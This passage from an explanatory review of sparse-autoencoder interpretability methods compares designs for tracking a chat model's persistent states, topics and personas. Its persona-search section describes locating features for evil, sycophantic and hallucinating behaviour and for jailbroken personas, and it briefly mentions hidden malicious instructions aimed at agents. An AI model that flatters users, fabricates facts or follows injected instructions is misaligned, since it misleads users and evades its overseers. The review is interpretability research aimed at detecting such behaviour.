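| 0.13 | Median feature, Pythia-160M | 0.3 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 8.7 |
| 0.44 | 95th percentile, Pythia-160M | 0.8 | 0.03% | almost 0 | 5.6 |
| 0.918 | A slow feature for cosmology, Gemma-2-2B | 8 | 43% | 0.02% | 0.8 |
| 0.999 | The highest value the design allows | 693 | 99% | 90% | 0.01 |

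Even at the cap, a state keeps only about 8% of its value after 2,500 tokens, and 2% by the end of a 4,000-token chat. It also changes very little in response to something the user says once. So a state can last through a long chat only if the feature keeps firing, which requires the model to keep putting the signal into the residual stream.

A very long memory would also make a feature fail the requirement that it change when the persona changes. If the user tells the model to stop playing the sailor, a state at the cap takes 693 tokens to fall by half, even if the model drops the persona at once.

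In practice the coefficients are far below the cap. The highest among the examples that Luo and colleagues list is the cosmology feature's 0.918, at which the feature's state halves in eight tokens. The training texts were only 256 tokens long, but their length had little effect. When the researchers varied it from 32 to 512 tokens, the median coefficient rose only from 0.122 to 0.151. Larger models had larger coefficients, but even at Pythia-12B's median of 0.338, a feature loses about two-thirds of its state at every token. When the researchers made all the features share one coefficient, it settled at about 0.04, so almost no state carried over from one token to the next.

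Luo and colleagues use "slow" as a relative term. They call the 1% of features with the highest coefficients (164 features) slow and the 50% with the lowest coefficients fast.

### Reconstruction, smoothness and explanations

To compare the designs, Luo and colleagues trained each on about the same number of tokens. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-2B. For the Temporal SAE, "slow" means the reserved group of features and "fast" means all the others.

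| Design | Variance explained | Smoothness: all / slow / fast | Explanation score: all / slow / fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.14 / – / – | 0.87 / – / – |
| Matryoshka | 0.72 | 0.15 / – / – | 0.89 / – / – |
| Temporal SAE | 0.70 | 0.13 / 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.85 / 0.86 |
| Persistent SAE | 0.73 | 0.12 / 0.03 / 0.18 | 0.85 / 0.79 / 0.89 |

The smoothness score takes a feature's largest jump between two adjacent tokens, divides it by how much the model's activation changed there, and averages over features and texts. Lower scores mean smoother features. For the explanation score, a language model describes a feature from the passages that activate it most, then uses the description to predict where else it fires.

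Learning slow features makes reconstruction only slightly worse, if at all. The Persistent SAE's decoder reads about 560 non-zero states per token, but most are small leftovers that probably give it little unfair advantage. With only the 20 largest, it explains 69% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK.

The smoothness scores for the Temporal SAE are less settled. On Gemma-2-2B, Bhalla and colleagues report 0.10 for the high-level group and 0.15 for the rest. On Pythia-160M they report 0.09 and 0.17, but Luo and colleagues trained their own version and got 0.18 and 0.11, so the high-level group, which should be smoother, was rougher. The result also depends on the measure. When Bhalla and colleagues compared the power in fast and slow oscillations, where lower again means smoother, the high-level features scored 0.75, barely below the 0.77 for the corresponding Matryoshka features.

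Slow features in the Persistent SAE are harder to explain than fast ones, scoring 0.79 compared with 0.89. This is probably partly because the test scores the per-token strength $a_j^{(t)}$ and not the state. A description like "cosmology" may fit a whole page without predicting which tokens on it will activate the feature. Fast features respond to easily predicted patterns, such as the phrase "all of" or the word "In" at the start of a sentence.

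Where slow features fire may hint at what they pick up. Fast features tend to fire on nouns, and slower ones on punctuation and conjunctions. Tigges and colleagues also found sentiment stored at punctuation. Perhaps some slow features fire at such storage points, and the autoencoder's memory keeps them active over the tokens in between. The SAE would then make it look as if the model restates the information at each token, when the model is in fact fetching it from the storage points. This is speculation, but it is a reason to look at the per-token strengths as well as the states.

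### Following the subject of a text

Luo and colleagues tested Persistent SAEs on text that changes subject abruptly. They made it by joining questions on abstract algebra, astronomy, business ethics, computer security and European history from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice benchmark. They then used a linear probe to identify the subject at each token from only some of the features. They scored the probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random token from one subject above a random token from another. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

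On Gemma-2-2B, the slowest 1% of features reached 0.80, compared with 0.83 for the whole dictionary and 0.56 for a random 1%. Using the subject labels to choose features did only slightly better than choosing the slowest ones. So training for reconstruction alone had concentrated most of the readable information about the subject in a small, identifiable set of features.

Averaging explains much of how states that halve within about ten tokens can still follow a subject. For example, a feature might fire at strength 10 on a random fifth of the tokens in legal text and a random twentieth of the tokens elsewhere. It is probably off at any given token in both cases, so one token is weak evidence of the subject. Its state, however, averages 2 in legal text and 0.5 elsewhere. With $\lambda_j = 0.918$, the state's random variation is about a fifth of the per-token variation, or roughly 0.8 in legal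 text and 0.5 elsewhere. The state therefore makes the two kinds of text fairly easy to tell apart, even though the feature itself switches on and off as much as before.

The real SAE behaves similarly. The researchers took one text made of sentences on four subjects and compared every pair of tokens using only the slow features. With the per-token strengths, the average similarity was 0.17 within a subject and 0.14 between subjects, a gap of 0.03. The gap was 0.57 with the states and 0.14 with the Temporal SAE's high-level group.

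If averaging has such a large effect, a moving average over an ordinary SAE might work just as well. Luo and colleagues tested this by applying their update rule to an already trained BatchTopK SAE.

| Features on Gemma-2-2B | Variance explained | AUC with 1% of features | AUC with all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, random order | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK, averaged with $\lambda = 0.9$, random order | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
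| BatchTopK, averaged with a learned $\lambda_j$, slowest first | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE, random order | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Persistent SAE, slowest first | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

When the probe can use all features, the crude moving average identifies the subject better than the Persistent SAE (0.91 vs. 0.83). The moving average ruins the reconstruction because it also smooths token-specific features, but a probe for the subject doesn't need those. The Persistent SAE, however, concentrates information about the subject in its slowest features. The ordinary SAE's slowest features carry little of this information, even with learned coefficients, so training features and timescales together does matter.

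The subject is concentrated in 164 features, which is still far more than one. In a related test, the researchers found each feature's eight "partners", the features that most often fire within 16 tokens of it. They then followed a text with a new document on either the same subject or a different one. The partners were more active when the subject continued, for up to 256 tokens into the new document. The original feature showed a smaller difference. Luo and colleagues conclude that subject information is spread over groups of features. If the model represents a persona in the same way, a search for "the sailor feature" might find several features that each represent part of the persona.

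### A test on dialogue data

In this work, the data closest to a chat is a public Anthropic dataset of short dialogues, which Bhalla and colleagues analyzed. Each example has two candidate replies, one chosen and one rejected by a human rater. The researchers averaged every Temporal SAE feature over each sequence, then looked for the features that differed most between rejected and chosen replies in 1,000 examples.

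Several of the Temporal SAE's top 15 features make sense, including "crime and malicious activities", "violent or aggressive behavior descriptions" and "etiquette and social behavior guidelines", which were all more active in rejected replies. A Matryoshka SAE produced less relevant features, such as "specific bicycle components". But the Temporal SAE's list also has "legal and formal language", "transition words and phrases", "phone numbers" and "the word the".

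Bhalla and colleagues traced some of the odd features to length. Rejected replies averaged 49 tokens and chosen ones 38. When one reply was harmful and the other useless, raters tended to choose the useless one, which was often a single irrelevant sentence. The harmful reply was longer and more likely to contain quotations and formal prose. The features for legal language and transition words tracked the difference in length more closely than the features about crime did. Detecting this pattern is a practical use of the method, because a model trained on these preferences could learn to give short, unhelpful replies.

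It is weak evidence about lasting states, though. An average over a sequence can give the same value for a feature that is weakly active throughout and one that fires strongly on two words. The two replies also continue the same conversation, so anything the features encode about the user or her intent largely cancels out of the comparison, leaving mainly the content and style of the replies. A high value for a "crime" feature could mean that the model is speaking as a criminal, or only that the reply mentions crime.

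They also tested steering with 30 features on Gemma-2-2B. A second model graded whether the output contained the intended concept and whether it was coherent, and Temporal SAE features gave the better trade-off between the two. At a very high steering strength, a feature for medical case reports still produced a readable case report about a smoker's chest X-ray, while the closest Matryoshka feature produced a string of repeated digits. This fits the idea that high-level features affect a passage's subject, while ordinary ones often affect the next word. The 30 features were mostly topics, including vaccines, cryptography and "rental and leasing concepts". The rental feature might suit the tenancy questions in the sample chat, but it doesn't describe the user or the assistant.

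### Is the slowness in the model?

One objection to these methods is that an autoencoder trained to be smooth, or built with a memory, will have smooth features whether or not the language model holds a lasting state. The strength of this objection depends on the autoencoder's design.

This objection is strongest against the Persistent SAE's states. On Gemma-2-2B, the per-token strengths of its slow features score 0.26 for smoothness (lower is smoother), which is rougher than an ordinary SAE's 0.14. The states computed from those strengths score 0.03, so all of their smoothness comes from the autoencoder's memory. The states could therefore still indicate a sailor after the model had stopped representing one, although with the learned coefficients this would last a few dozen tokens at most.

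TFA's predicted part changes slowly partly because it is a weighted average of past activations, and averages over overlapping stretches of text change slowly whatever they contain. But it also has to fit the current activation, and it did change at event boundaries in the stories.

The objection is weakest against the Temporal SAE, because its encoder receives one token's activation at a time. The loss affects which directions the SAE learns, but a high-level feature can stay on through a passage only if the signal is in the activations at those tokens. Bhalla and colleagues spliced four passages into one text and found that some features kept firing into later passages on unrelated subjects. They suggest that the model was retaining earlier context. The SAE has no memory that could explain the persistence, but the passages may have shared something that activated the features.

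Luo and colleagues measured $R_j(\tau)$, the persistence of the signal along a feature's direction, for the Temporal SAE's two groups of features and found no clear separation between the groups. So the contrastive loss may mostly make feature activations steadier without helping the SAE find signals that last longer.

Other evidence suggests that the model does carry signals forward. Ordinary SAEs have no memory and no reward for smoothness, yet the signal along their features' directions stays above average for hundreds of tokens. When Luo and colleagues sorted the Persistent SAE's features into fifths by the learned coefficient $\lambda_j$, the fifths with higher coefficients also had higher $R_j(\tau)$ across the lags. The projection in $R_j(\tau)$ comes from the model's own activations, so the autoencoder's memory can't inflate it. Training from five different starting points also gave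 nearly the same median coefficient, between 0.134 and 0.142.

A signal can last for hundreds of tokens even if the feature's memory lasts for only a few, because the feature can fire again as long as the model keeps expressing the topic. The memory helps across short gaps, but a longer one would only add error when the topic changed. As with the shuffled documents, it remains open whether the model maintains the topic or the text keeps renewing it. One control would be to apply the same moving average to word counts, since words like "galaxy" and "theorem" reveal the subject of an exam question without a language model. If word counts did as well as the slow features, the spliced-subject result would be weak evidence that the model itself maintains the topic.

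In nearly all of these tests, the information that persists across the text is subject matter. The probes predicted the exam subject, the particular question or the part of speech, and the published slow features have descriptions like "cosmology", "weather conditions" and "high-performance cars". One slow feature in Gemma-2-2B responds to "expressions of self-acceptance and emotional support in personal growth narratives". This is closer to a speaker's attitude, but it may just be another topic. The main exception is a case study in which Luo and colleagues look for malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads. Almost all the results also come from models without the training that creates the Assistant. Bhalla and colleagues trained a Temporal SAE on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, but only for a fifth of the usual number of steps, and they used it only to plot how its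 features cluster.

A feature that tracks topic could mislead someone looking for intent. In the sample chat, the user asks about notice periods, then a worn carpet, then the price of a van. A good topic feature should switch off at some point during these questions, but the plan to move out, which connects all three, stays the same.

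## Sparse autoencoders trained on whole turns

Der and colleagues use a more direct method to find features that describe more than a word or two. They average a model's activations over each turn and train an ordinary SAE on the averages, which gives one set of features per turn instead of one per token. They also train on chats rather than documents, so their SAEs can learn how an assistant behaves as well as what a text is about.

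Training SAEs on whole turns is partly meant to give researchers fewer activations to read. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that Anthropic's researchers search transcripts of worrying behaviour for the features behind it, and that per-token SAEs produce far too many activations to read. With 128 active features per token, a 200-token reply produces 25,600 activations, many of them for syntax or particular words. A turn-averaged SAE with the same limit produces about 128 for the whole reply.

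### Averaging as a filter

For a turn of $T$ tokens, the SAE's input is

$$\bar{\mathbf{x}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{x}^{(t)},$$

and training minimises the squared error between $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ and its reconstruction. The average has as many dimensions as a single token's vector, so existing SAE code works unchanged. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) had already used averaged activations in this way, but with only 256 features, on GPT-2 Medium and reasoning prompts.

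Der and colleagues describe averaging as a low-pass filter, which keeps the slowly varying part of a signal and cancels the fast part. Suppose a sailor signal has strength 1 on every token of a reply, and token-specific variation with a standard deviation of 5 is added to it. The signal is hard to detect on any one token. If the variation is independent between tokens, averaging over 100 of them leaves the signal at 1 and cuts the variation to $5/\sqrt{100} = 0.5$. Real activations are correlated from token to token, so the actual gain is smaller.

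A per-token SAE has to use many features to represent the current word and the likely next one, because these account for much of each activation. Averaging over a turn cancels most of that detail, so an SAE trained on the averages can lower its error more by learning features for topic, style or behaviour.

The model was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, and the text came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public collection of real conversations with chat models. The collection is older than the model, so Qwen was processing other models' replies. Each SAE had 32,768 features, with an average of 128 active. The main tests used activations from layer 19, about 70% of the way through the model, and SAEs trained only on the assistant's turns. One pass through the data covered 1.58 million turns and 266 million tokens, or about 168 tokens per turn.

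The turn-averaged SAE's squared error on held-out averages was 9.7% of their squared length. A per-token SAE had an error of 35.5% on the same averages, which suggests that they are quite different from its training data. The turn-averaged SAE did far worse on single tokens, where its error was 180% and predicting zero everywhere would have been better. Researchers therefore can't run it token by token to find where in a turn a feature is active.

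### What an average loses

Suppose the user in the sample chat writes a 200-token message about the carpet and mentions her plan to move only in the two tokens "moving out". A "planning to move" signal has strength 20 on those two tokens and 0 on the rest, while a "tired" signal has strength 1 on all 200. The per-token SAE discards any signal below 5. The turn-averaged SAE can use a lower threshold, say 0.5, because averaging has removed much of the noise.

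| | "Planning to move" | "Tired" |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the turn | 0.2 | 1 |
| Turn-averaged feature | Off | 1 |
| Per-token feature, largest value in the turn | 20 | Off |
| Per-token feature, sum over the turn | 40 | Off |

The turn-averaged SAE misses what is probably the most important phrase in the message, while the per-token SAE misses the signal that lasts. A steady signal of 0.2 would give the same average as the two-token burst. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) describes this ambiguity for averaged sparse features in general.

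How much this matters depends on what the model does after the phrase. If "moving out" comes at tokens 19 and 20 and the model then keeps the signal at 2 for the remaining 180 tokens, the average is $(2 \times 20 + 180 \times 2)/200 = 2$, and the feature fires. If the model instead stores the plan at one full stop and retrieves it when needed, the average stays low. A turn-averaged SAE is therefore best at finding information that the model repeats at every token. Der and colleagues acknowledge that models often concentrate information at particular tokens, such as the full stop after a sentence or the last token of a name, and leave the effect on averaging to later work.

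A model can depend heavily on the detail that averaging discards. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a robot-control model succeeded in 314 of 480 trials when researchers replaced its activations with a per-token SAE's reconstructions, but in only 13 when the reconstructions came from an SAE that used averaged activations. Controlling a robot arm probably needs more exact detail than keeping up a persona does, but a good description of a turn clearly can't replace the activations that produced it.

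### Keeping both kinds of feature

Der and colleagues tried two ways of getting turn-level and token-level features together. The *decoupled* design splits each activation into the turn's average and what remains:

$$\mathbf{x}^{(t)} = \bar{\mathbf{x}} + \left(\mathbf{x}^{(t)} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}\right).$$

It trains one SAE on the average and a separate one on the remainder, each with 64 active features. The sum of their outputs reconstructs each token with 21.2% error, compared with 16.2% for a per-token SAE.

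The decoupled design has a more serious problem with attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output. Removing a turn-level feature subtracts the same vector $\mathbf{v}$ from every token in the turn and from their average, so the remainder is $(\mathbf{x}^{(t)} - \mathbf{v}) - (\bar{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{v}) = \mathbf{x}^{(t)} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}$. The token-level SAE therefore gets the same input with or without the turn-level feature, and the measured effect of a persona feature on word choice is always zero.

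The *nested* design uses one SAE and requires half of its features to rebuild the average on their own:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \left\|\mathbf{x}^{(t)} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(t)}_{\mathrm{all}}\right\|^2 + \alpha \left\|\bar{\mathbf{x}} - \hat{\bar{\mathbf{x}}}_{\mathrm{inner}}\right\|^2 .$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(t)}_{\mathrm{all}}$ is the reconstruction of one token from all the features, and $\hat{\bar{\mathbf{x}}}_{\mathrm{inner}}$ is the reconstruction of the average from the inner 16,384. The weight $\alpha$ is 1. Both groups share an encoder and a decoder, so a change to the activations can affect both groups. The errors were 11.6% on averages and 16.7% on tokens, close to those of the two specialised SAEs.

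Turn-level features reduce the number of features that attribution has to consider, from about 128,000 to about 5,000 for a ten-turn chat of 250 tokens with SAEs at four layers. Der and colleagues used the method on a chat as long as 14 turns. However, when they changed one feature and measured the effect on another, attribution predicted the result less well for turn-averaged features than for the other two kinds. The nested features accounted for the largest share of the model's computation.

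Another experiment tested whether attribution can find the instruction behind a reply. The system prompt had 12 paragraphs, each giving a different instruction, and each of eight questions called for one of them. In every case the relevant paragraph's share of the attribution rose compared with a neutral request, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points with turn-averaged features. For a multiplication question, the share for the paragraph about showing one's working rose from 6.2% to 7.0%. Per-token and nested features gave nearly the same shifts, so the turn-averaged features are more convenient here but not more informative.

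### Identifying a turn and describing it

To compare the features themselves, Der and colleagues also needed one list of features per turn from the per-token SAE. They made this list in two ways: sum pooling ranks features by their total activation over the turn, and max pooling ranks them by their largest activation. A language model wrote a short description of every feature, and the tests used only these descriptions.

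In one test, a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw a list of feature descriptions and picked which of ten turns it belonged to. For the other tests, a model first summarised each turn under 24 headings, such as topic, tone, structure and persona. The judge then either chose which of two lists described the turn more completely or ranked all five lists. The last measure used text embeddings instead of the judge to compute how similar the descriptions were to the summary.

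| Features | Right turn out of ten | Pairwise comparisons won | Average rank (1 is best) | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% | 2.03 | 0.663 |
| Per-token, max pooling | 95.0% | 67.0% | 2.47 | 0.617 |
| Per-token, sum pooling | 87.0% | 60.2% | 2.36 | 0.647 |
| Nested, sum pooling | 70.6% | 31.5% | 3.36 | 0.658 |
| Nested, max pooling | 57.3% | 3.4% | 4.79 | 0.640 |

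Per-token features with max pooling are the best at identifying a turn because they pick out its rarest details. Turn-averaged features lose those details but describe the turn more completely. In one example, a model gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The leading per-token features were about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE had a feature for incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle, which is a property of the whole reply. The researchers chose such examples by hand for their contrast.

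The 87.9% is an average over four alternatives, and it is high partly because the nested lists were easy to beat. Against per-token features with max pooling, the turn-averaged features won 79.7% of the time. In *Circuits Updates*, Der and colleagues report 77% for turn-averaged against per-token features and don't explain the difference. They ask readers to treat the results there as preliminary.

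The choice of judge makes a larger difference. In a separate check, Sonnet chose the turn-averaged features 83% of the time when it answered freely, but 49% when the researchers supplied the opening of its answer, a common way to get output in a fixed format. For Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, supplying the opening raised the figure from 63% to 83%. Der and colleagues conclude that Sonnet is unreliable with a supplied opening. Three of the four combinations of judge and answer format favour turn averaging, so I trust the direction of the result more than its size.

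Some of the advantage may also come from how the descriptions were made. For turn-averaged features, the describing model received whole turns with one activation value each. For per-token features, it received turns with the active words marked, and its descriptions often began with "Tokens in...", which are less informative about a whole reply. Persona is also only one of the 24 headings, so a list can win a comparison without getting the persona right.

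Other work suggests that no single pooling rule is best. In *Latent Terms* (2026), document search worked slightly better when activations were summed than when only the maximum was kept, probably because repeated weak activations add up to useful evidence. For long inputs, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses the highest-scoring token, so that a long harmless context can't dilute a short harmful passage. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), max pooling detected social and governance themes best, but the last token alone worked best for environmental themes.

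The order of pooling and feature extraction can also matter. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares ways of detecting hallucinations in which a small network extracts features either before or after pooling. Max pooling improved by 0.7 to 5.7 points when the network came first. The order changed the results for averaging by at most 0.2 points, so at least on that task, averaging before extracting features worked about as well as averaging afterwards.

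### Looking for personas

Der and colleagues searched for persona features with contrastive prompts, which are pairs of instructions where one encourages a trait and the other suppresses it. For "evil", one instruction told the model to prioritise causing harm and suffering, and the other told it to prioritise wellbeing and safety. They did the same for hallucination (confidently inventing facts) and sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them even when they are wrong). Qwen answered 20 questions under five pairs of instructions per trait. Haiku 4.5 scored the answers, and the team dropped those that didn't match their instruction.

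They then divided each feature's mean activation on the encouraged answers by its mean on the suppressed ones. Persona vectors start from the same kind of averages but subtract one from the other, which gives a single direction per trait. The SAE instead gives a ranked list of features that it learned without reference to the traits.

| Trait | Top turn-averaged feature | Ratio | Top per-token feature | Ratio |
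|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | Dismissive, critical and insulting speech | 326 | Jailbroken AI personas giving harmful instructions | 203 |
| Hallucination | Assistant declining to predict uncertain events | 45 | Prepositions and conjunctions in fabricated factual narratives | 42 |
| Sycophancy | Friendly farewells and closing pleasantries | 76 | Jailbroken AI generating dangerous or offensive content | 86 |

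A jailbroken model is one that a user has talked into ignoring its safety rules. Both SAEs found relevant features for all three traits, though not always at the top of the lists. The turn-averaged list for evil also has a feature for roleplaying as evil personas (269), and the one for sycophancy has a feature for compliments and flattery (50). The per-token list for sycophancy has a feature for encouraging and validating phrases (59).

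The results also contain a lot of noise. The top turn-averaged feature for hallucination describes nearly the opposite behaviour, a model that declines to guess. Der and colleagues suspect that the paired instructions also changed the style of the answers in ways unrelated to the trait.

A turn-averaged feature for jailbroken personas appears in the top ten lists for evil, hallucination and sycophancy, and so does a similar per-token feature. This overlap may be more than noise. A flattering answer contains nothing dangerous or offensive, so the feature description can't fully explain the overlap. Perhaps these features respond to the model having been told to misbehave, whatever the misbehaviour is.

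The ratios don't show which SAE is better, and the researchers don't claim that they do. A ratio also doesn't measure how strongly a feature fires, since 326 could come from means of 3.26 and 0.01 or from means a hundred times smaller. The feature for insulting speech was active on 16% of the held-out data, about forty times the average for a dictionary in which 128 of 32,768 features are active at once. Insults are surely rarer than that in ordinary assistant replies, so the feature must also fire on things its description doesn't cover.

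The search also excluded features active on more than 20% of the held-out data. Those data were assistant turns, so a feature for the Assistant would be active too often to be listed.

Der and colleagues ran the same search with 240 further traits and published five examples. "Poetic" gave the cleanest result. Features for poems and verse filled both lists, and the top ratio for the turn-averaged SAE was 610. "Theatrical" produced a feature for archaic, flowery or mock-medieval writing (398), probably the closest match in these lists to the gruff sailor. "Concise" went badly, as its top turn-averaged feature was for a mixture of refusals and borderline harmful content, ahead of one for terse factual statements.

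Most of these features describe a kind of text, which isn't quite the same as a character. A poetic model writes verse, so a feature for verse will score highly whether or not anything in the model represents being a poet. A harder test would have an evil persona give ordinary directions to the station. Whether the "evil" features stayed active would show if they track the persona or the harmful content. The test used single answers to explicit instructions and involved no steering, so it doesn't show which of these the features track.

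### From one turn to the next

A turn-averaged SAE encodes each turn separately, so a sailor persona that lasts for forty replies appears as forty separate activations. To measure how long the persona persists, researchers still have to compare activations across turns.

Averaging makes that comparison easier because it gives one value per turn, so the persistence ratio $R_j$ can use a lag counted in the model's replies.

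Reply length can still distort the average, though. Suppose the sailor's only nautical language is two "aye"s per reply, each giving a signal of 20. The average is 2 in a 20-token reply and 0.2 in a 200-token reply. With the earlier example's threshold of 0.5, the feature would switch off in every long reply even though the sailor hadn't changed. Comparing replies of similar length would guard against this. A feature that is on in every reply might also reflect only two "aye"s each time, with nothing nautical in between.

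Der and colleagues also averaged over documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, around 150 times the length of a typical training turn, and the features still made sense. For a 27,000-token investment report, the turn-averaged SAE had features for macroeconomics, stock advice and index funds, while the per-token SAE missed the macroeconomics. They show two of about 50 documents. Averaging over a whole conversation is less suitable for tracking a state, because it loses the timing. A chat where the model switches from the sailor to the Assistant halfway through could have the same average as one where it plays a half-hearted sailor throughout.

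The choice of training turns also matters when using an SAE to study the user model. At layer 21, an SAE trained only on assistant turns had an error of 8.8% on those turns and 27.2% on user turns. Training on both reduced the error on user turns to 10.1% and left the error on assistant turns unchanged. The SAEs in the persona test were trained only on assistant turns.

### Predicting the neighbouring passage

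In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) extend averaging to ordinary text, which they cut into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. They argue that token-level training rewards features for reproducing words and formatting as much as for capturing meaning, and that wording, formatting and meaning all compete for the same few active slots. A feature that seems to detect backtracking in an argument may only detect the word "wait". It would then also fire when someone is asked to wait by a door, and miss a change of plan that doesn't contain the word.

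Averaging only partly answers this complaint, because an SAE that rebuilds an average still benefits from any wording that survives in it. Wang and colleagues therefore compare two objectives. *Mean-Chunk* rebuilds the chunk's own average, as a turn-averaged SAE does. *Cross-Chunk* takes the average of one chunk, $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_A$, and predicts the average of its neighbour in the same document, $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_B$, and the reverse:

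$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\left\|\bar{\mathbf{x}}_B - \hat{\mathbf{y}}(\bar{\mathbf{x}}_A)\right\|^2 + \left\|\bar{\mathbf{x}}_A - \hat{\mathbf{y}}(\bar{\mathbf{x}}_B)\right\|^2\right).$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ is the SAE's output, and the full loss has a small extra term that revives unused features. Only what the two passages share helps prediction, so training favours the subject over the exact words. A third version, *Joint-Chunk*, combines both objectives.

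*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. It encodes each step of a model's reasoning together with the steps before it, so the features need to capture only what the new step adds. This suits reasoning, but after the first step the features would presumably no longer capture a persona that stayed the same.

Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 features on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a model without chat training, using a billion tokens from the Pile. A language model then assessed a random sample of 1,000 features from each SAE. It judged that 34.8% of the sampled Mean-Chunk features represented a concept that no simple rule about wording could explain, compared with 17.2% for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.

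Cross-Chunk was better than the token-level SAEs at linking passages. The task was to match a chunk with another from the same document, out of 749 candidates, when the two shared at most a tenth of their vocabulary. The right chunk ranked in the top five 77.0% of the time with Cross-Chunk features, compared with 64.1% for a Temporal SAE, the best of the token-level designs.

Mean-Chunk's feature for backtracking detected 66% of cases in passages rewritten to remove the usual cue words, while the token-level features detected under 5%. This test puts the token-level SAEs at a disadvantage, because the rewriting removed the words that had activated their features. The Temporal SAE did best on the original passages, averaged over five kinds of reasoning.

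Wang and colleagues also measure persistence. They take the chance that a feature is on in two adjacent chunks of a document and subtract the chance that it is on in two chunks from different documents. Cross-Chunk scored highest on this *persistence lift*. The measure is related to the earlier one. If a feature is on in a fraction $q$ of chunks, its lift is

$$\Delta_j = qP - q^2 = q(1-q)\,\frac{P - q}{1 - q},$$

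where $P$ is the chance that it is on in a chunk given that it was on in the one before. The last fraction is the persistence ratio $R_j$ for a feature that is simply on or off. So the lift also depends on how often a feature fires. Two features that always last into the next chunk get lifts of 0.09 and 0.01 if they are on in 10% and 1% of chunks. Comparing average lifts is fair only between SAEs whose features fire about equally often.

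A bigger obstacle to reading this as evidence of a lasting state is that the researchers ran the model on each chunk separately, with no attention between chunks, so nothing could carry over from one to the next. A feature that is on in both chunks is on because each text activates it independently, so the method measures continuity in the text rather than the model's memory. It is still a sensible way to learn features for a document's subject. Neighbouring chunks share considerable content, since a dense network given one chunk's average could explain 68% of the variance in its neighbour's.

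In a chat, it matters whether the model reads each message alone or in context. Someone could train a Cross-Chunk SAE to predict a user's next message from her current one, which ought to favour features for whatever stays the same about her. But if the model read each message alone, the question about hiring a van would contain no hint of the rent increase, and the model would be unlikely to infer that she is moving out. If it read the messages in context, attention would already have copied parts of the earlier message into the later one's activations. The SAE could then do well by matching the copied wording, which the Cross-Chunk objective was meant to prevent.

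## Features for the character the model is playing

The persona search with turn-averaged SAEs mostly found features for kinds of text, such as verse or insults, and left open whether any feature tracks the character behind the text. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared a chat model's features when it answers as the Assistant, when it plays an assigned role and when it writes a story with characters. They conclude that the model builds an assigned role on top of the Assistant, but not a story character. They also found two features that are active when the model is in character, one for only a token or two and the other for long stretches of speech.

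### Three kinds of speaker

Danilov and colleagues studied Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model from Google with 34 layers. They applied published SAEs with about 65,000 features each at layers 9, 17 and 22.

For the Assistant setting, they took 100 everyday requests and remarks and rewrote each in 75 ways, so that the user expresses each of 25 emotions about the model, the user or a third party. In one version, the user is overjoyed because an airline has agreed to pay for her broken luggage handle. For the role setting, they used nearly the same messages but added a system prompt telling the model that it was Jamy, a janitor at a CD store; Jane, an English teacher; an assembly robot; or a dog named Poppy. For the story setting, they asked the model for a story about an everyday topic in which a character expresses one of the emotions. This gave 7,500 Assistant samples, 30,000 role samples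 and 5,000 stories, each with the first 50 tokens of the model's output.

The researchers chose emotional messages because they expected these to bring out the differences between speakers. The speakers did respond differently to the luggage message. The Assistant congratulates the user, Poppy wags her tail, and the robot whirrs and observes that humans experience something called "joy".

They read features only at the five tokens between the user's turn and the model's (the marker that closes one turn, a line break, the marker that opens the next, the word "model" and a last line break), at each "you" in the user's message, and at each "I" in the output. Earlier work had suggested that models gather information about the speaker at such places. This choice limits what the study can show about persistence, since a feature could be on at the last line break and off for the whole reply.

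### From 69,000 features to 529

Across the three layers, about 69,000 features fired at these positions. Three filters and a steering test reduced them to 529.

Danilov and colleagues kept a feature only if it fired at one of the boundary tokens in at least 40% of samples, or at pronouns in at least 60%. They describe the 40% as a share of all samples, but it must be a share of the samples within a setting, because one of the features they kept fires only in stories, which make up 12% of the total. They set the threshold this low because an SAE often splits one concept into two or three features that fire on different samples.

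They then removed features that fire about equally everywhere. There are six categories, namely the Assistant, the four roles and the stories. If $p_c$ is a feature's firing rate in category $c$ divided by the sum of its six rates, its normalised entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 6}\sum_{c=1}^{6} p_c \log p_c .$$

$H$ is 1 for a feature that fires equally often in all six categories, and the filter drops any feature with $H$ above 0.95. A feature that fires in every conversation and in no story has $H = 0.90$, so the filter keeps it. If the same feature also fired in a fifth of the stories, $H$ would be just over 0.95 and the filter would drop it. This affects the comparison between roles and stories below.

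The last filter tests whether features depend on wording. Danilov and colleagues changed "You are" in the role prompts to "You're" or "Respond as", and changed the story request to "Tell a story". In a harder version, they supplied the opening of a story and let the model continue it without being asked. A boundary feature had to stay active in at least 40% of samples under each change. Many story features met this threshold with the reworded request but not with the continuation. The researchers kept these as a separate group, which makes up 60% of the features found only in stories, so much of what sets stories apart has to do with starting one on request.

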